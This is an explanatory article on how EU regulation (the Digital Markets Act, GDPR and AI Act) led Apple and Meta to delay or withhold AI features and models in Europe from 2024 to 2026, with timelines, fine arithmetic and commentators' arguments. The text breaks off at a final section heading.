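# What the AI features Apple and Meta withheld from the EU show about the cost of regulation

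## What did Apple and Meta withhold in 2024, and what reasons did they give?

On 21 June 2024, Apple said it did not expect to bring Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, to EU users that year. On 17 July, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU. These models handle images, audio or video as well as text. Both companies cited European regulation, though no authority had banned either product.

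People who argue about AI regulation have cited the two announcements ever since, because they appear to show regulatory cost directly. Regulatory cost here means what users, developers or companies lose because of a rule, before anyone counts the rule's benefits. Most complaints that a law slows innovation can't be checked because they concern products that nobody ever built, but Apple and Meta had products on the way and named the region that would go without them. The argument came back in June 2026, when Apple held back Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple and the EU blamed each other for the delay (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

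Which law did each company have in mind, though? Three come up, and people mix them up constantly.

### The three laws

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) is a competition law for the largest digital platforms. It puts fixed duties on companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "gatekeepers", mainly because of their size. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover (or a market value of €75 billion) and runs a platform that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

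The duties then apply only to the company's designated services. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists Apple's as the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS (the iPhone's operating system) and, since April 2024, iPadOS (the iPad's). macOS, which runs Apple's laptops and desktops, is not on the list. Neither is Siri, although virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service the Commission can designate.

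The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper with a designated operating system to give rival makers of services and hardware free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. If iOS lets Apple's assistant do something on an iPhone, Apple must let rival assistants do it too. The duty therefore covers the iOS features Siri uses, even though Siri itself is not on the list. The gatekeeper may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the "integrity" of its system, provided it justifies them.

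A company that is unsure whether its plans comply can ask the Commission to review them, though the Commission may decline. The Commission can also issue a specification decision, which spells out what a gatekeeper has to do. According to European Commission guidance, such a decision carries no fine. If the Commission finds that a gatekeeper has not complied, it can impose a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, or up to 20% if the gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years.

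The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies of any size use personal data. It affects AI mostly through training, because a company that trains a model on people's posts is processing personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so. One such ground is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company proceed without asking first if people's rights do not outweigh its interest and people can object. National authorities enforce the law, and Meta's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

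The EU adopted the AI Act, its law on AI systems and models, in 2024 and is applying it in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. None of this applied yet in the summer of 2024, and nothing in the Act prohibits multimodal models, as heise online's *Meta* pointed out that July.

### Apple's three features

Earlier in June, Apple (2024) had presented Apple Intelligence as generative AI combined with a user's "personal context". The announcement of 21 June covered Apple Intelligence and two other features. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* reported that EU users would miss Apple Intelligence's tools for rewriting text, its image generator, custom emoji and, later, a more capable Siri. The second feature, iPhone Mirroring, lets people operate their iPhone from a Mac.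 The third, a set of enhancements to SharePlay Screen Sharing, lets one person control another's screen to help them.

Two of the three, then, are not really AI features. Like Apple Intelligence, though, they need deep access to the device, and that seems to be what worried Apple. In a statement reprinted in *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties" under the DMA. It feared that the interoperability duty "could force us to compromise the integrity of our products" and put users' privacy and data security at risk. The duty had applied to iOS for about three months by then.

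The law's exception also uses the word "integrity", and it exists to prevent roughly the harm Apple described. Apple's statement did not explain why the exception would not have been enough, or name a function that would be dangerous to share. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Apple had not specified how the DMA would affect its products, and MacRumors found it unclear how long the delay would last or what Apple might have to change. MacRumors also reported that Mac users would not get the features, even though macOS is not a designated service, and Apple's statement gave no reason for that. Apple did promise to work with the Commission on a solution, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024).

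The European Commission did not explain in detail what the duty could require of an assistant until July 2026, and it gave that explanation to Google. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* set out eleven Android features that Google must open to rival AI services.

A user could, for example, order dinner by speaking the wake word of a rival company's assistant, even if the phone's screen is off. The assistant would open the food delivery app in a separate virtual window, read what it shows, pick the usual dish and add the address while the user does something else. To make this possible, Google has to let the rival assistant detect its wake word at any time and operate other apps the way a person would. Other measures give rivals access to the contents of the screen and the data that apps keep on the phone. Much of this had been almost exclusive to Gemini, Google's own assistant. Users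 decide which assistants get which access, and Google has until August 2027 to make most of it work.

This decision binds Google, not Apple, but it shows that Apple was worried about a real risk. An assistant with those powers from a careless or dishonest developer could expose a great deal about its user.

Whether the integrity exception would have helped Apple is harder to say, because the Commission's reading of it has changed. In a specification decision addressed to Apple after the 2024 announcement, the Commission treated integrity as separate from security and privacy. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), it held that the legislators had considered cyber security and data protection as justifications and rejected them. Those are close to the two harms Apple had named. In the later Android decision, however, the Commission allowed Google to require certification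 before a rival gets the five most sensitive features. *Keeping the Gate* calls this a contradiction. Neither decision existed in June 2024, so "uncertainties" was a fair description of the law, though the DMA did give Apple a way to put the question to the Commission.

### Meta and the Irish regulator

Meta's July announcement followed a dispute over training data. In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram in the EU and its close neighbours, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). From 22 May, the company sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Fratta (2024), Meta's head of engagement on privacy policy, defended the plan in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and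 Responsible Way*, writing that the company would exclude private messages and minors' accounts, honour every objection, and rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Public posts by adults who did not object could therefore be used for training.

The Irish Examiner's *Meta pauses AI data collection in EU* reports that the privacy group NOYB called on authorities in eleven countries to act. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe* says the complaint alleged that Meta had no valid legitimate interest, that "artificial intelligence technology" was too vague a purpose, that the company discouraged people from objecting, and that nobody could reverse the processing. The complaint asked for an urgent halt.

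Meta paused the training on 14 June, but accounts differ on how the pause came about. Fratta, writing that day, called it a "request" from the regulator to delay. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed a "decision by Meta" that followed intensive engagement. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* wrote that Meta had been "ordered" to pause. The difference matters because an order would amount to an official ban on the training, while a request leaves the decision to the company. Neither Meta nor the regulator described an order. The closest description is probably a request that Meta felt it could not safely refuse.

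They also disagree about the months before. Meta told Axios that it had briefed regulators well in advance, received minimal feedback and dealt with it. The Irish regulator says it found a number of issues and told Meta about them. In September 2024 the regulator asked the board of European data protection authorities for a common opinion, which came in December. Meta then revised its plan to include a simpler objection form, longer notice and more filtering of the data, and set 27 May 2025 as the new start date for training.

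The first product Meta withheld as a result was Meta AI, its assistant. Fratta wrote that without local information Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch the assistant for now. Meta gave quality as its reason and did not say that the law forbade an assistant trained without European posts.

### The July announcement

Meta went further in its 17 July statement to Axios. It said it would withhold the next multimodal model in Llama, its family of language models, from the EU, along with future multimodal models, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It would still release a larger, text-only version of Llama 3 in the EU.

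Meta did not name a law in that sentence. heise online received much the same statement and could not tell whether Meta meant the AI Act, the DMA or the GDPR. Axios reported that Meta's problem was how to train on Europeans' data while complying with the GDPR, not the AI Act. A Meta representative added that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. Meta also planned to release the model in the United Kingdom, whose law is nearly identical to the GDPR. Its complaint was therefore at least as much about waiting for regulators to answer as about the text of the GDPR.

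This still doesn't explain why Europeans could have the text model but not the multimodal one. The GDPR covers text as well as pictures, and the June dispute was about written posts and comments as much as photos. Meta gave no reason for the distinction in its statement. Perhaps it was that photos and videos often show faces, but that is a guess.

Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other companies can download it, run it on their own machines, adapt it and build it into what they sell. Withholding a model like this therefore hurts businesses more than withholding an app, because every firm that would have built on it loses out. Axios reported that European companies would be shut out despite the open licence, and that even firms from elsewhere might be unable to offer products using the models in Europe.

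### Whom the Llama 3.2 licence excluded

The second of those fears did not come true. Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy and modify the models. The agreement also incorporates Meta's *Use Policy*, which withholds the rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of a product that contains such a model are exempt. The developer Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, also found a notice on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that Meta had disallowed access from the EU.

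Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains the consequences, some of which are odd. An American company may build a product on the multimodal model, even using developers in its own Berlin office, and sell it to customers in Berlin. A company based in Berlin may not build the same product, but its American subsidiary may if the Berlin company takes no part in development or distribution. Someone who lives in Lyon and works directly for a Boston firm may use the model for work but not for a hobby project.

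Meta's exclusion depends almost entirely on where the developer is based, rather than where the users are. EU consumers could still get products that included multimodal Llama if developers based elsewhere made them. EU developers lost access to a free model that their foreign competitors could use, even in products sold in the EU. The exclusion also doesn't match where the GDPR applies, since that law covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well, and Meta's clause mentions only the EU.

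### Two different laws

Neither Apple nor Meta cited the AI Act, though coverage often blames it for both decisions. Apple cited only the DMA. Meta's statement named no law, but according to Axios the company was referring to the GDPR. Going by the companies' own reasons, scrapping the AI Act in 2024 would not have brought Apple Intelligence or multimodal Llama to Europeans.

The Apple case concerns a competition law and a product feature, while the Meta case concerns data protection law and a downloadable model. The interoperability duty applies only to gatekeepers, so a small phone maker could have launched the same features as Apple without sharing anything. Meta is also a gatekeeper, but the duty does not cover Llama because Meta's designated services include no operating system or virtual assistant. The GDPR, however, applies to Meta's competitors as well. Fratta complained that Google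 and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

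## What reached Europeans later, and what is still missing?

The two best-known products withheld in 2024 reached Europeans within a year. Meta added its assistant to its European apps in March 2025, and Apple Intelligence came to iPhones and iPads in the EU on 31 March. But Meta's licences barred EU developers from using its multimodal Llama models, and iPhone Mirroring was still missing in September 2025. In 2026 Apple withheld Siri AI and later a device that depends on it.

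The delays below run from a product's first public release anywhere to its release in the EU. "So far" means up to 5 December 2026.

| Feature | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Delay | Status in December 2026, unless dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on Macs | 28 October 2024 | 28 October 2024 | None | Available |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Available |
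| iPhone Mirroring | 16 September 2024 | None by September 2025 | At least 12 months | Missing in September 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | 15 September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Available |
| Meta AI in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Available |
| Multimodal Llama, for developers based in the EU | 25 September 2024 | None | No end date | Excluded under the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences |
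| Siri AI on Macs | 14 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 | None | Available |
| Siri AI on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches | 14 September 2026 | None | 12 weeks so far | Withheld, no date |
| HomeView | 13 November 2026 | None | 3 weeks so far | Not on sale, no date |

### Apple's features in 2024 and 2025

Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features in late October 2024 with iOS 18.1, in US English only, according to 9to5Mac. Mac owners in the EU could use them the same day if they set their Mac and Siri to US English, which was more than MacRumors' June report had led them to expect. Apple said the features would reach iPhones and iPads in the EU in April 2025, and released them a day early, on March 31, with iOS 18.4. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Apple's announcements did not explain how it had settled the "regulatory uncertainties" it cited in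 June 2024.

Apple presented a more capable Siri in 2024 but postponed it in all countries in March 2025. The EU delay therefore did not deprive Europeans of that feature until September 2026, when Apple had a rebuilt assistant to release.

The next dispute was over Live Translation, which lets people hear a conversation translated through their AirPods. Apple released it on 15 September 2025 with another batch of Apple Intelligence features, but turned it off for anyone who was in the European Union and whose Apple account was also registered there. An American visiting Paris could therefore use it, and so could a Parisian visiting New York.

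Apple gave its explanation eight days later, in a statement opposing the DMA as a whole. The interoperability duty covers rival hardware as well as rival apps, so if iOS helps AirPods translate a conversation, Apple has to offer the same help to other makers' headphones. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) says that the company processes these conversations on the device, where even Apple can't access them, and that it needed to do more engineering work to keep other companies from accessing them too.

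In the statement, Apple also explained why the DMA affected its 2024 decision on iPhone Mirroring, even though the feature appears on a Mac and macOS is not a designated service. Apple said it would have to offer the feature to non-Apple devices and had found no way to do so without putting all the data on a user's iPhone at risk. The Mac only displays the picture, while iOS has to share the screen and accept commands from outside. Apple gave a similar reason for holding back two functions of its Maps app, Visited Places and Preferred Routes, which store a person's movements on the phone. It did not mention enhanced screen sharing, the third feature it withheld in 2024.

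In 2024 Apple had complained of uncertainty. Now it understood what the Commission wanted and thought it dangerous. It wrote that it would be illegal to give these features to its own users before other companies' products had them, and that the Commission had rejected its suggestions for protecting users' data. The law had become clearer in the meantime. The Commission had opened two specification proceedings on Apple in September 2024, and its decisions set out what iOS must share with other makers' devices, including easier pairing for headphones and watches.

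Apple also wrote that the DMA's rules "only apply to Apple", naming Samsung as a larger rival that they don't cover. That is fair about Samsung's phones, but they run Google's Android, a designated service with the same interoperability duty. The day after the statement, in its response to the Commission's review of the DMA, Apple (2025) recommended that the EU repeal the law and replace it with something better suited. If the law stayed, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce it instead of the Commission. BEUC, which represents Europe's consumer organisations, responded within a day in *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025). It regretted Apple's request and defended the DMA as a way to give people more choice.

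In November, Apple announced that Live Translation would launch in the EU, and it released the feature there in December 2025 with iOS 26.2, three months after the first release. So Apple was able to solve at least one of the problems in the September statement through engineering. It had used stronger language about iPhone Mirroring, which was a year late by then.

### Meta's assistant came, but its multimodal models did not

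Meta AI had been available in the United States since September 2023. In March 2025, Meta began bringing a reduced version to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in Europe. Europeans could chat with the assistant by text in six languages, but they could not create or edit images with it or ask it about a photo.

Meta also said that it had not trained the underlying model on data from its EU users. Nine months earlier, Fratta had given the lack of local data as the reason for not launching. The model still lacked that data in March 2025, but Meta launched anyway. The model may have improved enough to do without it, or Meta may have decided that a plain assistant was better than none while competitors signed up its users. In either case, the Irish regulator's request to pause training had not made a launch impossible.

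Meta began the training on 27 May 2025, about eleven months later than it had first planned, using public posts and what people type to Meta AI. Four days earlier, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne had rejected a German consumer association's request for an emergency order against the training. Because the court ruled in urgent proceedings, it did not settle every question about the GDPR, but its decision removed the last immediate obstacle.

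Meta kept its restriction on EU developers when it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. The model's use policy contains the same EU clause as the policy for Llama 3.2, with the same exemption for end users.

The clause's wording barely changed, but it now excluded more. Llama 3.2 had included small text-only models, which a company in Berlin could download and build on like anyone else. The two models Meta released as Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, both take images as well as text, so the clause covered the whole release.

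Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no reason for excluding European developers. Concern about training data would be an odd reason, because nine days after releasing the model Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on Europeans' posts.

### Apple withholds Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI and said that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (Apple, 2026) lists what they would miss, including an app for returning to earlier conversations, writing tools, a Siri mode in the iPhone's camera and a wider version of Visual Intelligence, the feature that answers questions about what the user is looking at. Macs and the Vision Pro headset would still get Siri AI in the EU. Apple gave no date for iPhones and iPads, as Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. When it announced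 a delay in 2024, it had ruled out a release only for the rest of that year.

Some press reports, such as iClarified's *Apple Says DMA Will Delay Siri AI on iPhone and iPad* (2026), wrongly included watchOS 27 among the systems that would have Siri AI in the EU. Apple's announcement rules this out because Siri AI on a watch needs a paired iPhone that also has it, and Apple's Irish website lists the watch among the excluded devices.

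Developers in the EU also cannot test or use the new Siri AI features in their apps for iPhones, iPads and watches, even if most of their customers live in America.

Apple said that as soon as it offered Siri AI in the EU, it would legally have to give any other assistant direct access to users' private data and the power to operate other apps. Such an assistant, it said, could read and send messages, buy things and open files without the user watching. Apple added that security researchers had already shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change account settings.

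Apple's proposed remedy was the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between rival assistants and the phone. Presumably a rival would send its request to the agent instead of reading the messages or operating the app itself. Apple said this would give rivals the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. In the announcement, it did not explain which requests the agent would refuse or whether Siri AI would also have to go through it. Both points matter because the law requires equal access.

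Apple also wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first, then introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. If that period had started with the public release in September 2026, rivals would have waited until March 2028 to be able to do everything Siri AI could do at launch.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission replied the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching new products, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him confirming "a few contacts" with Apple, which sounds like less than the months of rejected proposals that Apple described. Regnier also faulted Apple on safety, saying it had failed to develop a way of sharing access that met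 the EU's own privacy and security standards. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Commission's position was that Apple wanted to launch its assistant before it allowed other AI providers to compete effectively.

The European Commission later published its account in its *EU Citizens Q&A*, which Lefebvre (2026) reported on in August in *Siri AI en Europe*. The Commission says it is "incorrect" that the DMA stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI. It says Apple may launch whatever it likes, provided that it gives others access to equivalent features, subject to the user's consent. It adds that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the DMA and had asked for an exemption of "18+ months". In the Commission's view, such an exemption would be illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position in a young market.

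The two accounts hardly disagree about the 18 months. Apple's gradual rollout and the Commission's "exemption" are almost certainly the same request. During those months Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked, which the interoperability duty forbids. The DMA allows exemptions only on grounds of public health or public security, and it allows suspensions where a duty would threaten the viability of a company's business in the EU. Apple's plan does not obviously qualify for either.

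The two claims about a ban are also compatible. Apple can't lawfully launch Siri AI on iPhones without sharing access. The Commission is right that Apple could launch it with sharing, but Apple declined to do so.

Apple and the Commission disagree about what the sharing would involve. Apple spoke of nearly unlimited access for any AI system without the user's continuing control, while the Commission speaks of access that the user has agreed to. The talks were private, so neither description can be checked against them. The best available guide is the Android decision of July 2026, which provides for user choice and for certification for the most sensitive features. Those terms are much milder than what Apple had described a month earlier, though an assistant that a user has approved can still be hijacked in the way Apple warned about.

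The same decision weakens the Commission's stance on timing. Google got about thirteen months to open most of the Android features, and it can keep Gemini on the market while rivals wait. In practice, this is close to what Apple had asked for, although it is not formally an exemption, because a specification decision takes no position on whether the company already complies. One difference is that Gemini was already on people's phones when the Commission stepped in, whereas Siri AI was new. Another is that the Commission set Google a binding timetable.

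### From the June call to HomeView

Three weeks after the announcement, on 30 June, Apple's chief executive Tim Cook spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. An EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange" and said work would continue, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by MacRumors (2026). Neither side gave details. In *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, Stanciuc (2026) took the vague language to mean that they had agreed on very little.

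Apple (2026) began releasing Siri AI to the public on 14 September with its new operating systems, at first in English only. According to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, those five languages were to follow in October, and Apple announced more languages on 26 October. German was not among the five, so many Europeans would not have had Siri AI in their own language that autumn, whatever the Commission had decided. Access in the EU also depended on the device. Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026) described an assistant that works on Macs sold in Europe but stays locked on the iPhone.

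In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, accused the regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". On 13 October, Apple took a softer tone, writing in a footnote that it was "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward" (quoted in Olma, 2026, *Welcome Apple HomeView*). Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, found some hope in the new wording, but the footnote included no date or description of a compromise.

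The footnote accompanied the news that Apple would not sell HomeView, its new display for controlling a smart home, anywhere in the EU because Siri AI is unavailable on iOS there. Charlton (2026), in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union*, gives the American price as $299 and notes that Apple offered no timeline. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) describes it as the first time the dispute had affected Apple's hardware. Until then, Europeans could buy every Apple device, but some functions were missing.

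Olma thinks it made sense for Apple not to sell a reduced HomeView, because the device does not work at all without Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. He also points out that Apple itself designed the device to depend on them, which in effect stops the company from selling its own hardware.

HomeView went on sale on 13 November in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026). English is widely used in all seven countries, and Siri AI on the device works only in English. Most of the EU might therefore have had to wait anyway, though the language limit would not explain why Ireland was left out.

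Any launch date for the EU is still a rumour. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in early October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman put the best case at about five more months, which would mean March 2027. Schwuchow guesses at the same season. He expects the finished version of Siri AI with iOS 27.5 and thinks the EU could get it then, much as it got Apple Intelligence with iOS 18.4. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) adds some supporting hearsay, a podcaster's remark, picked up at an Apple event, that the outlook was better than the footnote suggested.

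Apple has not confirmed any of this. According to Thesis9's article, published on 5 December from a text last edited on 19 November, Siri AI was still missing from iPhones in the EU and HomeView was still not for sale there.

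## Why would a company hold back a product, and what do the two sides infer from it?

Leaving out an iPhone's main new feature makes the phone harder to sell, so Apple needs a good reason to do it in Europe. Some commentators think the reason is that the DMA makes launching the feature in the EU too risky. Others think Apple would rather drop a feature than share it with rivals, and that it uses the missing feature to turn Europeans against the law. Both sides made their arguments within days of the June 2024 announcement and hardly changed them for Siri AI.

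### Thompson's case for withholding

Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology business on his site Stratechery, made the best-known case for the risk explanation in *The E.U. Goes Too Far* (July 2024). Software costs a fortune to write, but one more user costs almost nothing, so a company normally gains by serving every region it can, even one with annoying rules. Thompson thinks the DMA has spoiled this bargain. His argument, with one premise that other people had to fill in, runs like this:

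1. A fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, including money it earned outside Europe.
2. The EU supplies only part of that revenue. Thompson puts it at 7% for Apple and 10% for Meta.
3. A company can't be sure in advance that a new feature complies.
4. Each EU launch therefore carries an expected cost, which is the chance of a fine times its size, plus the engineering work for a separate European version.
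5. When that cost exceeds what the feature would earn in Europe, the company does better to withhold it, and Europeans get fewer features.

Thompson expected Apple and Meta to keep selling their existing products in the EU but hold back more of their new ones. He thought newer companies might never enter the market.

### The fine and the 7%

Apple's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was $478.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). A fine of 10% of that revenue would be $47.9 billion. If 7% of the revenue came from the EU, Apple took in $33.5 billion there, and the fine would equal 17 months of its EU revenue.

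But the 7% is the EU's approximate share of global App Store revenue, not of Apple's total revenue. Luca Maestri, then Apple's finance chief, gave analysts the figure in early 2024, as 9to5Mac's *Apple says the EU accounts for just 7%* reported. One transcript recorded him as saying "absolute revenue", and Gruber (2024), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, quoted it that way before adding a correction. Gruber argues that the difference hardly matters, since Europeans have no reason to spend more or less in the App Store than anyone else. That assumption is weak, because people can buy many iPhones and few apps.

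Apple's quarterly results give sales for "Europe", a region that, as Gruber points out, also includes Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and the whole Middle East. In the quarter to September 2026, the region brought in $32.0 billion of Apple's $114.5 billion, or 28%. The EU's share must be lower, but if it were really 7%, the EU would make up only a quarter of Apple's "Europe". That is hard to believe, since the EU includes Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

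The table shows how the result changes with the share. The last column assumes that Apple makes about 28 cents of profit on each dollar of sales in the EU, the same as elsewhere.

| EU share of Apple's revenue | Yearly EU revenue | A 10% fine, in months of EU revenue | A 10% fine, in years of EU profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $33.5 billion | 17 | 5.2 |
| 10% | $47.9 billion | 12 | 3.6 |
| 15% | $71.8 billion | 8 | 2.4 |
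| 20% | $95.8 billion | 6 | 1.8 |
| 28% | $134.1 billion | 4 | 1.3 |

If the EU accounts for more than 10% of Apple's global revenue, Thompson is wrong that the largest fine exceeds a year's EU revenue. But companies care about profit, and his argument still holds for profit, because even at a 28% share the fine would exceed a year of Apple's European profit.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that total EU revenue matters to a company deciding whether to leave, while Apple was deciding whether to add a feature to phones it would go on selling in Europe anyway. It had to compare the extra profit from the feature with the extra risk of a fine. Suppose Apple saw a 1% chance that launching Siri AI would bring the maximum fine. The expected cost would be $479 million, and Apple should withhold Siri AI if the feature would add less than that to European profits. At a 0.1% chance, the threshold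 drops to $48 million. So the decision depends almost entirely on the probability of a fine, which Thompson doesn't estimate.

The fines so far suggest that a maximum fine is very unlikely. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025) reports that Apple had failed to let app developers freely steer customers to offers outside the App Store, and that Meta had failed to give people the choice of a service that uses less of their data. Apple's fine of $571 million (AP, 2025) was about 0.14% of its revenue for the fiscal year, or half a day's sales. The legal maximum was about seventy times as large.

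Neither fine concerned AI or the interoperability duty. A year later, they were still the only two fines, although the European Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026). In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi doubted that such low fines would change what the companies do.

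Gruber had predicted much worse, seeing no reason to expect less than the maximum fine under the DMA. In March 2024 the Commission had fined Apple €1.8 billion under older competition law for hindering the music service Spotify, and nearly all of that was a lump sum added as a deterrent. In fairness to Apple, it made its first decision to withhold features in June 2024, three months after the Spotify fine and before the milder ones. By the time it made its decision on Siri AI, it knew about the milder fines too.

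Even with low fines, companies still have to pay for the engineering. Apple told a Commission workshop on the DMA that its engineers had spent "hundreds of thousands of hours" on changes to comply with the law.

The arithmetic doesn't fit Llama at all. Meta's dispute there was over the GDPR, which caps fines at 4% of worldwide revenue.

### Could Apple have asked first?

In *The EU Is Reaping What It Sows With the DMA* (Daring Fireball, 2024), Gruber treated a delay as ordinary caution. He put Apple's exposure at $40–80 billion and wrote that it would be "recklessly irresponsible" to launch an integrated feature without being certain that it complied. He added that the Commission does not give such assurances in advance. He also quoted Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, who had just told CNBC that her "toolbox" included fines, doubled fines and the potential break-up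 of companies. In his view, if Apple had been acting out of spite, it would have announced that the features would never come while the DMA remained in place.

The technology writer Ian Betteridge called the claim about assurances ignorant at best. In *Apple delays AI in the EU. Maybe*, Betteridge (2024) pointed to Article 8(3) of the DMA, which provides for consulting the Commission beforehand.

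Both sides are partly right. Apple can ask the Commission, but the Commission doesn't have to answer, and a formal answer is slow. The Commission took about six months to reach its specification decisions on Apple, and about as long for the one on Android. Apple shows its new software in June and releases it in September, so it would have to take a feature to the Commission long before announcing it publicly. Apple says it did this with Siri AI, presenting its plans about six months before the announcement, according to a Reuters report quoted in *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), a running collection of reactions by the software developer Michael Tsai.

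Jack Wellborn, one of the bloggers in Tsai's collection, thinks the Commission would rather judge a feature after its release, once other companies have complained or approved. Another, Wojtek Pietrusiewicz, replied that Apple treats app developers the same way. When developers ask whether Apple will approve an idea, it tells them to build the app, submit it and see.

"Absolute certainty" is also a higher standard than Apple has applied to itself. In October 2024, five months before the specification decisions on iOS, it promised to bring Apple Intelligence to European iPhones the following April. Apple either had some private reassurance or accepted a bit of risk.

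### Do the enforcers mind?

In *Apple’s new DMA criticism, EU-only feature delays, and what’s next* (2025), the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz blamed the Commission's priorities more than uncertainty. He argued that the enforcers "either disregard or actively welcome" the damage to Apple's products in the EU. He saw two ways for Apple to comply. It could give other developers deep access with strong safeguards that users control, which would mean treating its own apps as untrusted too. Or it could concede everything to the Commission and abandon the reputation for privacy that sets its products apart. He thought Apple was trying the first approach, and that the Commission was unwilling to recognise the security concerns behind it.

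The European Commission's *DMA Review* concedes that users may notice "small frictions" and "less seamless integration", and calls these changes necessary to give people real choice. The Commission expects the inconvenience to fade as users get used to the new options. That may be true of a browser choice screen, but users can't get used to a feature that a company withholds from them.

"Disregard" goes too far, however, because the Android decision allows certification. "Actively welcome" is even harder to defend. If officials had wanted a worse iPhone, Vestager ought to have been pleased in June 2024, but she was annoyed.

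### Vestager's remark

A few days after Apple's announcement, Vestager told a conference in Brussels that she found it "very interesting" that Apple would deploy AI only where it had no duty to enable competition. She called this a "stunning open declaration" that Apple knew it was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already", as 9to5Mac and AppleInsider reported.

Thompson thought this made no sense. He argued that Vestager should have been "taking a victory lap", because a phone with fewer features is easier to compete with, and Apple had made itself the weaker company she claimed to want by withholding its AI.

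He is right about competition between phones, but the interoperability duty concerns competition on the iPhone itself, and there Vestager has a point. The duty covers only what Apple's own services use, so rivals can claim much less while Siri AI stays off European iPhones. Apple loses a feature, and the makers of other assistants lose the chance to get the same access to the phone. If Apple would rather have nobody offer such an assistant than have several companies offer one, exclusivity must be worth a lot to it.

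This is more plausible because, as Barczentewicz notes, Apple can reasonably assume that other countries may copy the DMA. It could then reuse its European engineering elsewhere. But a safe and popular European version would also be the best argument for such laws, which gives Apple a reason not to build it.

Apple replies that sharing is dangerous and that it withholds features to protect users. Tsai finds this hard to reconcile with what iPhones already allow. People can install a mail app with built-in AI and give its maker their password, which exposes more than letting an assistant search messages stored on the phone. Cory Birdsong, also in Tsai's collection, doubts that even Siri AI can be secure if it reads private data, takes in outside text and has access to the internet. These objections don't show that sharing is safe, but they make it less obvious that the danger begins only when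 Apple gives rivals access.

### Withholding as a bargaining move

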